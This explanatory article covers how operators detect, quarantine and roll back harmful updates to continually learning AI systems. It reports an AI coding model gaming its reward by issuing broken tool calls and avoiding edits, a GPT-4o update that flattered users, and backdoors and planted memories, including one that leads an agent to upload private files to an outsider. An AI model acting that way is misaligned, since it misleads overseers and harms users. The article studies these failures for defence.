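# Detecting and rolling back harmful updates in continually learning models

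## How a deployed model keeps learning, and what makes an update harmful

Continual learning means updating a machine-learning system step by step on new data while it keeps what it learned earlier. Most large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, do not learn this way. The developer trains the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output), tests the model and releases it, after which the weights stay fixed. A user's corrections do not change them. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that when Claude seems to remember a user from one week to the next, the product is looking up stored text in a separate database.

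A deployed product can change even while its model's weights are frozen, and a few companies now retrain the weights several times a day. Any such change can make the product worse, and the operator then has to notice the problem, find the change that caused it and undo that change. Here, an *update* is any lasting change to a deployed system's weights, edited facts, memories or skills. The *update stream* is the ordered sequence of data and updates the system receives. An update is *harmful* if it makes later behaviour worse by some stated standard, such as a shop's written refund policy or a coding model's score on a fixed set of tasks. The standard has to come first because the same change can look fine on one measure and bad on another.

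### Where the change is stored

The most direct way to change a model is to keep training it. A neural network spreads what it learns across its weights, so it is hard to locate where the new learning is stored. A variant that needs less compute leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on called an adapter, usually with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Transformer compares an adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook, which can change a recipe but can't turn the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual. Removing the adapter undoes a harmful update by restoring the original model, but it also discards everything else the adapter learned.

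Fact editing also changes the weights, but it targets a single association, such as which firm supplies a product. *Memory in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveys the main techniques. ROME rewrites a fact with a rank-one change to weights in the network's middle layers, which means adding the product of one column and one row of numbers to an existing table of weights. MEND computes a quick local adjustment from a simplified training gradient, and MEMIT extends direct editing to tens of thousands of facts. Zhang and colleagues report that sequential or batched edits readily affect things they were not meant to change.

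Memories and skills are stored outside the weights, as text or code that the model reads when it needs them. A memory might be one line about a customer's preferences. A skill is a procedure written as instructions or a program. An agent (a model that acts through tools such as a browser or a payment system) loads the skill when a matching task comes up. Notes, wikis and skill files are the main way today's agents accumulate knowledge, according to *Learning in a world of notes* (2026), a blog post from Engram, a startup that trains models to use such notes.

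### Why the order of updates matters

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey that draws on 683 papers, put all these stores into one notation. The state of a system at step $t$ is

$$A_t = (\Theta_t, M_t, T_t, W_t),$$

where $\Theta_t$ stands for the model's parameters (edited facts included), $M_t$ for its memory, $T_t$ for its tools and skills, and $W_t$ for its workflow rules. Their full model separates the steps between an experience and a lasting change: the agent acts, receives feedback, generates candidate updates, selects one or none of them, and commits the result. A shorter form is enough for most purposes:

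$$A_{t+1} = U(A_t, d_t).$$

Here $d_t$ is the data that arrives at step $t$, such as a batch of conversations or a corrected fact, and $U$ is the procedure that turns it into a change.

An update is hard to undo because $U$ takes the old state as an input. Three updates give $A_3 = U(U(U(A_0, d_0), d_1), d_2)$. Each update starts from the state the previous one produced, so the same data in a different order generally produces a different state. If an assistant reads a notice that sets the return period at 30 days and later one that sets it at 60, it ends up with 60, but if it reads them in the opposite order, it ends up with 30. This path dependence also affects updates whose own data is sound. If $d_0$ was false, the system processed $d_1$ and $d_2$ with the false belief already in place, and deleting $d_0$ from the log does not reprocess them (the section on reverting parameters gives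 the arithmetic).

A model in a live product also helps to produce its own next batch of training data. Cursor, a maker of AI programming tools, has trained two of its models on users' reactions to whichever version was in service. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) explains that the method, a form of reinforcement learning (training by reward), needs suggestions made by the current model, so older data is unsuitable. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) gives the same reason for retraining Cursor's coding model, Composer, so often. A harmful version therefore affects the reactions that train its successor. Even if someone later removes the bad update from the log, the log will still contain many responses to a model that had learned from it.

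New training can also destroy old learning. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and they first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago. A model stores old and new learning in the same weights, so training only on new material overwrites the old. Transformer reports some evidence that larger language models forget more than smaller ones. The usual remedy is *rehearsal*, which means mixing old training examples into the new data. Someone has to keep those old examples, and if one of them is false, the model learns it again in every round.

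Manufacturers often have too much sensor data to store it all and retrain on it repeatedly. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, used data from Bosch, whose maintenance models had to handle 25 product configurations over five years while older configurations stayed in use. Continual-learning methods reduced cost-related indicators by more than 40% relative to baselines that included ordinary fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration.

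### What changes after release in late 2026

Most deployed models still keep the same weights between named releases. Cursor is the best-documented exception. Its Tab model, which suggests a programmer's next edit, handled over 400 million requests a day in September 2025, and the company needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next training step. Jain notes that most other providers ship a new model only every few months. The Composer loop, which Cursor described in March 2026, is slower, at about five hours per cycle. In each cycle, the company collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from user interactions, converts them into reward signals, adjusts all the weights, runs its test suites and releases the new version if it finds no significant regression. SpaceX has since bought Cursor and renamed it Grok Build on 30 November 2026, as Engadget's *Cursor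 has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports. It is unclear whether the loop still runs at the same pace.

Outside programming, a startup called Trajectory retrains open-source models for other businesses. One of its first clients was Decagon, which builds customer-service assistants. Trajectory periodically retrains Decagon's model on conversations that the assistant failed to resolve and passed to a human, according to Infobae's *La nueva apuesta de exinvestigadores de Apple y Google* (2026). UA.News' *Trajectory startup raises $45M in Series A round* adds that Harvey and Rogo, which serve lawyers and financial analysts, also use the platform, and that Trajectory is opening it to the public.

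The big general-purpose assistants, by contrast, keep their weights fixed between releases and change what they store. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes memories as files that several agents can share and carry from one session to the next. In May 2026 the company added "dreaming" as a research preview. This scheduled process reads past sessions and memory stores, extracts patterns and rewrites the memories. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), customers can let the changes happen automatically or review them first. OpenAI has moved ChatGPT from saved memories in 2024 to a process that it also calls dreaming, and released a new version in 2026. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* repeats OpenAI's example of a memory about going to Singapore in July, which is rewritten in the past tense once the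 trip is over. The passage of time can now trigger an update even if the user has said nothing new. Cursor's and Anthropic's announcements do not mention fact editing.

### Attack, error and drift

Some harmful updates begin with poisoned input, which is false or malicious material that someone plants where the system will learn from it. A company that sells fine-tuning can filter a customer's whole dataset before training starts, but a continually learning agent may encounter the poisoned items one at a time. The essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that this makes them much harder to detect.

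Other harmful updates begin with an accidental error in the data or the reward. Jain's simplified version of Tab's reward shows that a small error is enough. An accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If the user accepts with probability *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25, so the model does better by showing it whenever *p* exceeds 25%. If someone had mistakenly entered 0.75 for the penalty too, the threshold would have been 50%, and training would have pushed the model to withhold suggestions with a 25% to 50% chance of being accepted.

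Two real cases come from Cursor's model Composer. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which the model issued an invalid tool call (a malformed request to read a file or run a command). Since discarded examples carried no penalty, Composer learned to issue broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because code it had not written could not lower its reward. The problem was not visible in the reward, but the rate at which Composer edited code would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not changed the reward function. Such mistakes are easier to catch in programming, since code works or fails. According to Infobae, success is harder to measure in other fields. A refund assistant with a slightly wrong reward could probably run for longer before anyone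 noticed.

Drift can occur without an attacker or an identifiable mistake. Chen and colleagues describe a possible mechanism in which the system keeps selecting updates that worked where they were made, then reuses them more widely than their success justified. They do not claim that usefulness and safety are opposed in general, but they cite work in which experience from benign tasks made agents less safe in web-based and embodied settings. For example, suppose a manager grants one customer a goodwill refund for a late parcel. The memory of that case is accurate, but if a summary then describes such refunds as usual practice and a skill makes them standard procedure, the shop ends up with a refund policy that nobody chose.

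Stale skills do not fit neatly under any of these headings, because the skill was right when the agent wrote it and its environment later changed. *When Agent Skills Go Stale* (Soatto, 2026) compared the reuse of skills before and after such changes in four task settings with two models. Skills that had once helped could lower task performance by more than 10 percentage points, or raise execution cost by nearly 40%, compared with having no skill. In some cases the success rate held steady while the savings in execution cost shrank, which a test that counts only successes would miss.

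The repair depends on the origin of the harm. An investigator may be able to find a forged document, since it is a single item. A faulty reward causes new harm in every cycle until someone corrects it. If the harm comes from drift, there may be no single update whose removal would help.

### Why tests before release say less

Tests of a frozen model are run on the same weights that users will get. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls this the last-mover advantage of safety work, because the model doesn't change after filtering, safety training and evaluation. Continual learning removes this advantage. A column in Mint cites research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which a one-billion-parameter model went from solving none of a set of puzzles to solving over 70% after training on notes it had generated itself. The test was narrow, but it gives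 an idea of how much a small model's abilities can change once its weights start to change. The column also warns that further training can erode the safety behaviour that the developer built in.

Testers could try to imitate the later state. The essay argues that this is harder than it looks for memory, because months of use build up chains of cause and effect that a synthetic memory store of the same size would lack. Testers could instead test the live system at regular intervals, but this is expensive. Composer's five-hour cycle includes a test of each version before release, but the schedule limits the amount of testing, and Cursor noticed the falling edit rate through monitoring. The next section covers quarantine, which keeps a candidate update out of use until it passes its tests.

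How much this matters depends on the kind of update. The essay separates bounded updates, which keep the system close to the version the developer tested, from unbounded ones, which can carry it arbitrarily far away. It also separates readable updates from opaque ones. A bounded, readable change is easier to revert because someone can open the file, see the false line and restore the previous version. Anthropic offers its customers this ability, with a log that shows which agent and session a memory came from. Zhang and colleagues warn that procedures written into the weights are impossible to revert and that side effects can accumulate. Adapters fall in between because an operator can detach them but not read them.

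However, storing memory as text does not guarantee that errors will be easy to find or fix. ChatGPT now writes a memory summary that users can read and correct, as Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* describes, but Tom's Guide reports that OpenAI has admitted users cannot see everything the memory holds. Text is also easy to copy, and once a false line has spread to several files, each copy has to be corrected.

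### A forged refund rule

An invented example shows how quickly that can happen. An online retailer runs an assistant that answers customers and can pay refunds. Each night, the retailer updates the assistant by training an adapter on the day's conversations, correcting individual product facts, and letting an automatic process tidy the assistant's memories and skills. $A_{10}$ is the assistant's state at the start of day 10, and $d_{10}$ is everything that arrives during that day.

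Part of $d_{10}$ is a forged note that appears to come from a kettle supplier. According to the note, a customer who reports a faulty lid gets a full refund without returning the kettle, but the retailer's real policy requires the return. The assistant saves the note as a memory. That night the tidying process copies the rule into a summary of supplier terms and then into the skill for handling refund requests. On day 11 the assistant starts paying refunds under the false rule, and those conversations join the training data for the following night.

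If an employee spots the forgery a few days later and deletes the note, the assistant will keep paying refunds. The summary and the skill are *descendants* of the note (items derived from it), and both still contain the rule. By then the adapter has also trained on several days of conversations in which the assistant applied the rule. Deleting items also can't recover the refunds already paid.

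## Quarantine: testing an update before it takes effect

The retailer's assistant was acting on the forged refund rule within a day of receiving it. Quarantine puts a delay and a set of tests between writing an update and using it. The operator stores the candidate update where it can't influence live behaviour and tests what it would do before deciding whether to promote it to live use.

### From candidate to decision

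The operator first logs what the candidate update would change, which process proposed it and which sources it came from. For the refund rule, the log would list a single supplier note from an unverified sender. Before seeing any results, the operator also writes down what the update is meant to change. Lonkar (2026) describes this kind of procedure in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, where the operator freezes the candidate at this point so that the version released is the one that was tested.

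Next, the operator applies the update to a copy of the live system. The copy should be a full snapshot, including memories and skills, and it should go through the nightly tidying too. A test of the forged note might have found little wrong if it had stopped before the rule reached the refund skill.

The operator then runs the live version and the copy on the same probe set and compares the results. Lonkar turns the comparison into two conditions. If $\Delta_r$ is the average change in score on measure $r$, the candidate passes when

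$$\Delta_r \ge \delta_r \ \text{ for at least one target measure, and } \ \Delta_r \ge -\epsilon_r \ \text{ for every protected measure.}$$

Here $\delta_r$ is the smallest improvement worth having and $\epsilon_r$ is the largest tolerable loss. The operator sets both in advance. The retailer might require that the share of requests the assistant resolves rise by at least two percentage points, and that its score on following the returns policy fall by no more than one point.

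The operator measures improvement against the live version but losses against an older, fixed reference version. If each night's version only had to stay within a point of the previous night's, the assistant could lose 30 points in a month without failing a test. The reference eventually goes out of date, and replacing it requires a separate test of the new reference against the old one. The losses permitted at each replacement still add up, but the operator knows the largest total loss the procedure allows.

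The probe questions also have to be new to whoever built the candidate. If a developer sees which questions the candidate got wrong and adjusts the update to fix those answers, the same questions are no longer an independent test.

After the comparison, the operator checks whether the update changed anything outside its declared purpose and how it behaves on a small share of real traffic. The operator can then promote the candidate, reject it or narrow it. The retailer could narrow the kettle note by keeping it as a record of what the supplier claims and barring the assistant from paying refunds based on it. If there are too few tests to decide, the live version stays in place, as it does after a rejection. Lonkar still recommends logging the two outcomes separately, because the difference affects what the developer does next.

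### Permission before usefulness

Suppose the retailer ranks candidate updates by customer satisfaction. The forged rule would score very well, since customers like getting their money back without having to return a kettle. A genuine correction to the kettle's listed capacity would add almost nothing. If the retailer deducted points for breaking policy, a large enough gain in satisfaction would outweigh the deduction. Ranking by usefulness tends to favor updates that break constraints, because breaking a constraint can raise an update's score. The retailer therefore needs to check permission first and rank only the updates that pass.

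Chen and colleagues use separate terms in their notation for a candidate's estimated usefulness and for the safety and authorization evidence it needs before the system commits it. Lonkar likewise treats permission as a set of pass-or-fail checks that no score can offset. These checks can be lists of permitted tools, limits on network access and resource use, or required human approvals. A trained classifier can help sort candidates, but he advises against relying on one alone where a violation would be unacceptable.

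Permission to store an item is also different from permission to act on it. A system can file a document or remember a preference without treating it as an instruction. Chen and colleagues use the term *activation authority* for a stored item's permission to influence a later decision or action. The assistant could safely have stored the kettle note as evidence of what someone claimed, but labeling it that way would have helped only if the tidying process had copied the label along with the text.

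The retailer could also demand more evidence for rules that authorize payments, such as confirmation from a second source. The sources would have to be independent, because someone who can plant one forged note can probably plant another. As Chen and colleagues point out, a permission check covers only the requirements that someone has written down. If the retailer had never recorded that a refund requires a return, the forged rule would have passed the check.

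### How often a test set misses a fault

A permitted update can still contain a fault, and a probe set can miss it. Say the fault shows on a share $p$ of inputs, and the operator tests $n$ inputs drawn independently at random from the same traffic. Each test misses the fault with probability $1-p$, so all of them miss it with probability

$$(1-p)^n.$$

If one conversation in 1,000 concerns a faulty kettle lid, an operator who runs 500 random tests will miss a fault in the lid rule with probability $0.999^{500}$, or about 61%.

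| Share of inputs showing the fault | Missed by 500 tests | Missed by 3,000 tests | Missed by 30,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.7% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 61% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 74% | 5% |

The same formula gives an upper bound on the fault rate when $n$ tests produce no failures. A fault with rate $p$ has a 5% chance of escaping all $n$ tests when $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. Solving for $p$ gives $p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, which is close to $3/n$ because $-\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly 3. Zero failures in 500 tests therefore leave a 95% upper bound of about 0.6% on the fault rate. This is weak assurance for a busy product, since a fault at that rate would appear 2.4 million times a day in Cursor Tab's 400 million daily requests.

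Targeted tests can do much better than random ones. If the log shows that a candidate affects refunds for one supplier, 20 refund requests about that supplier's kettles would expose the forged rule almost at once. Random tests are for faults that nobody thought to look for. The formula assumes that the inputs are independent, but ten questions from one customer's session provide less information than ten questions from ten customers. It also assumes that the fault can appear during the test, which isn't true of faults that appear only later (the subject of the next section).

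Stopping a test as soon as the results look good can also produce a false result. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, simulated an auditor who recalculated a standard statistical bound after every five samples and stopped once it looked good enough. The auditor was supposed to approve a bad update no more than 5% of the time, but approved 33% of updates whose rate of unwanted change was exactly at the 2% limit. Two methods designed for continuous monitoring kept the false approval rate at 3.3% or lower.

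Pioneer Agent, a system from Fastino Labs, uses a simple count. It diagnoses the failures of a small deployed model, builds training data to correct them, retrains the model and tests the result. As Atreja, White and colleagues (2026) explain in *Pioneer Agent*, a candidate may break at most two answers that the old model got right, and it must also meet that limit on the test set from the previous round. (Their description of the training loop is stricter than their formula and rejects a candidate that breaks exactly two.)

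In one trial, the deployed model sorted customer requests into 30 categories and got 453 of 2,999 wrong. The retrained version got 450 of those 453 right and broke one of 198 answers that had been correct. The agent then added 17 training examples aimed at the remaining failures, but accuracy fell from 99.3% to 98.5%, so the agent went back to the earlier version. The 99.3% is hard to interpret because the training data included corrected versions of the failures that made up the test. The count of broken answers is more useful, but 198 is a small sample. An update that broke 1% of previously correct answers would have about a 68% chance of breaking two or fewer out of 198. Testing such an update on all 2,546 correct answers in the log would have revealed about 25 breakages.

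Atreja and colleagues also simulated seven deployments in which the share of poisoned logs rose from 15% to 40%. Pioneer Agent's released versions never got worse, but the design guaranteed this, because the agent kept its previous version whenever retraining lowered the score. An ordinary pipeline that retrained on everything, used for comparison, dropped from 71.6% to 62.6% accuracy on a set of maths problems at the first noisy stage. On a trivia test, the pipeline slipped only from 34.0% to 33.1% but finished 43 points behind Pioneer Agent, a gap that the preprint's abstract describes as a fall of up to 43 points in the pipeline's own performance. In a separate experiment that gave every method correct labels, Pioneer Agent scored 72.2% and training on clean data alone scored 71.2%, a difference of about six answers on 572 questions.

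### An update that passed its tests

These calculations assume that the test detects the fault when it appears, but OpenAI's tests missed one in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that went out on 25 April and made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. Free users were back on the earlier version by the 29th, with paying users due to follow that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

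Willison (2025) notes that OpenAI had made five major updates to ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o since its launch. The company tested this update both offline and on real users. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that the offline evaluations did not detect the problem. Human testers were told to assess tone and style, but their instructions did not explicitly mention sycophancy. Some of them still said that the model seemed slightly off. But OpenAI had also run A/B tests, which give some users the new version and compare their reactions with those of users on the old one. Users' favorable reactions to the new version persuaded the company to launch it.

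A larger sample would probably have made things worse. The model's sycophancy was common enough for users to notice within days, so it must have appeared many times in the tests, where it counted as a success because people tend to like being agreed with. The training had a similar bias. The Decoder reports that OpenAI gave too much weight to immediate thumbs-up ratings, and a forum summary, *OpenAI rolls back sycophantic GPT-4o update*, adds that a new reward signal based on user feedback had probably amplified the behaviour. Users' approval thus helped to shape the update and then to pass its tests. OpenAI has since said that it will treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, and it has added an "alpha" testing phase.

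Lonkar simulated an evaluator that overscores updates in this way. Each campaign offered ten candidate updates, each equally likely to be good (a true effect of +0.25) or harmful (−0.10). A candidate needed an improvement of at least 0.05 to pass. The evaluator added a fixed amount, $b$, to each score, and a naive rule allowed for sampling error but not for $b$. Lonkar ran 3,000 campaigns for each setting.

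With $b = 0.25$, the naive rule let at least one harmful update through in 2,997 of the 3,000 campaigns. Chance alone would leave about three campaigns with no harmful candidate among the ten ($3{,}000/2^{10} \approx 2.9$), so the rule stopped essentially nothing. With $b$ at 0 or 0.10, it let no harmful updates through. The jump follows from the chosen numbers, since a harmful update appears to score $-0.10 + b$, which exceeds 0.05 only when $b$ is more than 0.15. The simulation therefore doesn't measure how often real evaluators go wrong, but it shows that a test can fail suddenly once the evaluator's optimism exceeds the margin. More samples don't help, as the naive rule did just as badly with 80,000 observations per test as with 5,000.

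Lonkar's remedy is to measure the optimism. On a separate sample, the operator scores the candidate with both the everyday evaluator and a more trustworthy reference, such as a panel of human judges who don't know which version they are grading. The operator then subtracts a cautious estimate of the difference:

$$L = \Big(\bar d - \sqrt{\tfrac{2\ln(1/e)}{n}}\Big) - \Big(\bar w + \sqrt{\tfrac{8\ln(1/c)}{m}}\Big).$$

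Here $\bar d$ is the average improvement measured by the everyday evaluator over $n$ tests, and $\bar w$ is the average amount by which that evaluator exceeded the reference over $m$ tests. The square roots allow for sampling error, and $e$ and $c$ are the accepted chances of a mistake. The candidate passes only if $L$ clears the threshold. Under this rule, no harmful update got through in any of the nine main settings. With 3,000 campaigns per setting, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful updates getting through is 0.000998 in each.

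The correction depends on the evaluator being about as optimistic on the calibration sample as on the real tests. Lonkar also ran a version in which the evaluator's optimism was 0.25 on the real tests but only 0.05 on the calibration sample. A harmful update then appeared to score $-0.10 + 0.25 - 0.05 = 0.10$, and the corrected rule let harmful updates through in all 3,000 campaigns. In OpenAI's case, the uneasy testers were the closest thing to a reference, but the company gave more weight to users' ratings. The simulation results come from one independent researcher, and nobody has yet tried the procedure on a real agent.

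### Changes outside the declared scope

An update can improve its target scores and still change answers on unrelated subjects. Yet regulators have begun to rely on declarations of what an update will change. Usama and Qadir point out that the EU AI Act exempts learning-driven changes from a new assessment if the first assessment already covered them, and that the US Food and Drug Administration lets medical device makers specify future modifications in advance. Both arrangements assume that the update does only what the developer declared.

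Usama and Qadir propose a way to check this. Before training, the developer commits to a region of inputs, $E$, called the change envelope, and publishes a digital fingerprint of its definition so that nobody can redraw it later. Every decision that changes outside the envelope counts as leakage:

$$\lambda(E) = P(\text{old and new decisions differ} \mid \text{input is outside } E).$$

The operator only has to compare two models' decisions, so no one needs to know the right answers. A limit on the total amount of change would not be a substitute, because a useful update is supposed to change some decisions. In one example, the declared region made up 8.9% of the traffic, and the update changed 23.7% of the decisions inside it. Those changes alone amounted to 2.1% of all decisions, so the update would have failed a 2% overall limit even if it had changed nothing outside that region.

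The tests covered models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and mostly used multiple-choice questions from 11 domains. Ordinary training changed many decisions outside an update's declared scope. After a small medical update to a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, 9.9% of decisions outside medicine changed. Average accuracy outside medicine rose by 1.1 points, but 7.7% of those answers switched between right and wrong, so the average alone would have hidden these changes. Across the narrow updates for a domain or a policy, only about 7% to 36% of the changed decisions fell inside the declared scope.

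The worst of these taught the model to classify science and technology news as business. It worked on most of those articles, but it also changed 21.8% of decisions on everything else and lowered accuracy there by 10.5 points. In the training data, business was always option C and technology always option D, so the model had partly learned to prefer the letter C. When Usama and Qadir shuffled the options, leakage fell from 21.8% to 7.9%. A probe set containing only news articles would not have revealed this leakage.

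The researchers found one training method that contained the leakage without giving up much of the intended change. It penalizes the model in training for drifting from the live model's answers on ordinary, unlabelled questions in the format used in deployment. With this penalty, leakage from the news update fell to 1.6%, and the model still refiled the articles. The leakage results held up on questions the researchers had set aside until the end. However, the penalty reduced the Qwen model's gain in medical accuracy from 2.8 points with ordinary training to between 1.5 and 2.2 points in the contained versions.

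The method works for decisions but not for open conversation. Processing the same requests in different batches changed the substance of 11% to 21% of an unmodified model's chat responses, so no update could meet a limit of 5% or even 10%. The retailer could probably still apply the check to the yes-or-no decision to pay a refund, but not to the wording of a reply. A low average can also hide large changes in one group of questions. One edited model had an overall leak rate of 5.3% but changed about 90% of answers to a group of questions about closely related facts, so the retailer would want a separate limit for refunds.

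The allowed leakage also adds up over time. If each update may leak 5%, the limits guarantee nothing after about 20 updates, which is less than a month for a system that updates nightly. A change envelope also would not have stopped the forged note, because the note changed only its stated subject, the refund terms for one supplier's kettles. The check limits where an update acts but doesn't test whether the change is right. It also counts beneficial changes outside the envelope as leakage.

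### Limited traffic

Before fully promoting the candidate, the operator can expose it to a small share of real use, which engineers call a canary release. Lonkar suggests limiting not only the number of requests but also which customers see the candidate, which tools it may use, how many tool calls it makes and how long it runs. The operator should also decide in advance when the trial must stop and who has the authority to stop it. The candidate must not learn during the trial, or the version under observation will no longer be the one that passed the earlier tests.

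Splitting live traffic may suit an assistant that only summarises documents. Lonkar considers shadow running or human approval more appropriate for an assistant that can pay refunds. In shadow running, the candidate processes real requests but its actions have no effect, so the retailer can see which refunds the candidate would have paid.

A canary release is good at finding common faults but poor at finding rare ones. If the retailer handles 2,000 conversations a day and sends 1% of them to the candidate, the candidate gets 20. A fault that appears once in 1,000 conversations would turn up about once every 50 days. Shadow running on all 2,000 would show it about twice a day, but it would require running two systems. GPT-4o's sycophantic update had already passed a trial with real users, so testing on real traffic helps only if someone is measuring the relevant behavior.

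### The cost of waiting

A cautious rule can also reject good updates. In Lonkar's simulation with 5,000 observations per sample, the corrected rule accepted 53% to 76% of the beneficial candidates, while the naive rule accepted them all. With 20,000 observations, the corrected rule also accepted them all, though Lonkar had chosen effects that were easy to tell apart.

The samples can be expensive. To confirm an improvement that exceeds its threshold by 0.10, with three measures to check, Lonkar calculates that the first candidate needs 84,564 observations per measure. Four-fifths of them go on checking the evaluator. The hundredth candidate needs 231,929, because the procedure spreads a fixed allowance for mistakes over an endless series of candidates and leaves less for each new one. The figures are deliberately conservative, but a shop with 2,000 conversations a day would need six weeks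 of traffic to test the first candidate on a single measure. Checking for leakage is far cheaper. Usama and Qadir show that if an update leaks nothing, an operator could establish that it stays under 2% with 172 unlabelled comparisons, close to the theoretical minimum of 149. (That minimum is the $3/n$ rule again, as $3/0.02 = 150$.)

Tests with automatic scoring can also be quick. The Pioneer Agent trial on customer requests took about an hour and cost an estimated $3.48, including diagnosis, two rounds of training and one reversal. The long delays come mostly from questions that need human judgement.

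How long to quarantine an update depends at least as much on the size of the possible loss as on its probability. For example, an update might have a 95% chance of saving the retailer $50 a day and a 5% chance of losing it $2,000 a day until someone notices. Releasing it immediately has an expected value of $0.95 \times 50 - 0.05 \times 2{,}000$, a loss of $52.50 a day, so testing is worth the delay. If the bad outcome cost only $500 a day, immediate release would have an expected gain of $22.50 a day. It therefore makes sense to sort updates by risk, and Lonkar recommends doing so before the results are in. A change of wording can go through quickly, while a change to who gets paid should meet stricter limits and may need human approval.

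Delaying an update can cause harm if the update corrects something dangerous. If the supplier's note had been a genuine recall of kettles with lids that burst open, six weeks in quarantine would have been much worse than a few mistaken refunds. In that case, the retailer could have narrowed the update so that the assistant warned customers immediately while a person confirmed the refund terms.

Because of path dependence, waiting also makes the test results less reliable. A candidate that passed on a copy of $A_{10}$ may behave differently when the retailer adds it to $A_{16}$, after five other nights of changes. The retailer has to either repeat at least some of the tests on a copy of $A_{16}$ or hold back the other updates until it finishes testing the first one.

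## Delayed effects: harm that appears after the tests are passed

Even a properly tested update can pass quarantine and do harm weeks later. The input that triggers the fault may not have arrived yet, or the assistant may have stored a false memory that it hasn't retrieved. Some updates become harmful only when combined with a later one, and many small changes, each within its limits, can add up to a large one. A longer quarantine allows more time for a rare input to arrive, but it can't reveal harm that depends on a future update.

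### Waiting for a trigger

Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, trained a classifier to sort messages from online newsgroups. They gave it a backdoor, a hidden fault that changes the output only when the input contains a particular trigger, in this case the name of the baseball player Ray Lankford. The classifier handled hockey messages normally unless the name appeared at the end, when it usually filed them under baseball, so a tester would have had to try that name to find the fault.

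A fault that concerns a rare subject stays out of sight in the same way. Suppose the forged supplier note had been about a discontinued travel kettle that comes up in one request in 20,000. With 2,000 requests a day, the retailer gets a request about it every 10 days on average. The chance that none arrives in the first $t$ days is

$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{20{,}000}\right)^{2{,}000t} \approx e^{-t/10},$$

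which is 37% after 10 days and 5% after 30. The retailer updates the assistant every night, so by the time the fault first shows, about ten later updates rest on the bad one.

This calculation assumes that the requests arrive independently and at a steady rate. People probably use travel kettles mostly in summer, so a fault introduced in September could stay hidden for much longer than 30 days. The retailer may also miss the first wrong refund, since a customer who gets money too easily has little reason to complain. If the retailer catches one such refund in five, the average wait rises from 10 days to 50, and there is a 55% chance that the fault is still undiscovered after 30 days.

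### Faults that outlast later training

If the false rule is in the assistant's weights, the nightly training may erase it before the trigger arrives. Guo and colleagues tested this mainly on image classifiers that learned several tasks in sequence, with a backdoor planted in the first task. In one set of tests, ResNet18, a small image-recognition network, learned five tasks, each with a pair of object categories. Three well-known types of backdoor stopped working after two or three new tasks. Their success rate still averaged 73% to 75% over all five tasks because they worked well in the early ones.

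Two types that the researchers designed to last did not fade this way. Their success rates averaged 90% and 92% in the same comparison. One had success rates between 82% and 95% across 36 combinations of network, dataset and learning method. In the newsgroup test, the player's name still worked 85% of the time after the tenth and last task.

Defences did little against the durable backdoors. SentiNet, which looks for a part of the image that dominates the decision, lowered the success rate from 90% to 89.5%. I-BAU, which searches for small input changes that cause wrong answers and adjusts the model to resist them, lowered it to 88%. However, the researchers had adapted the backdoors to these two defences, so the result doesn't show how well they work against a fault that wasn't designed to evade them.

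The ordinary backdoors faded through catastrophic forgetting, so a method that prevents forgetting may also preserve a fault. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that backdoors in language models could survive clean fine-tuning after release, and that methods that reduce forgetting made them more persistent as long as the model kept its ability on the targeted task.

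Safety training doesn't reliably remove such faults either. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) notes that researchers have explored clean fine-tuning as a remedy that requires few resources, but that some poisoning survives it. It also cites *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), in which models trained to write vulnerable code in response to a trigger kept doing so after reinforcement learning meant to make them helpful, honest and harmless.

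An accidental fault in the retailer's adapter would probably fade like the ordinary backdoors, since nobody designed it to last. But the retailer can't work out from the 2024 experiments how many nights that would take. Each new task in them involved thousands of images and many passes through the data, while one night of customer conversations may change the adapter much less. Creating the durable backdoors also required interfering with the training procedure, which takes far more access than the sender of a forged note has.

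### Memories that nobody has called up

A false memory can sit unused until the assistant has a reason to retrieve it, and further training does not weaken it. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik et al., 2026) gives the example of a fabricated memory that a user always wants exported files uploaded to an outside address. The memory has no effect until the user exports something. If that happens two months later, the assistant could send a private file to a stranger, long after the document that planted the memory has disappeared from the conversation.

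Three things have to happen before such a memory does harm:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{written}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{written}) \times P(\text{acted on} \mid \text{retrieved}).$$

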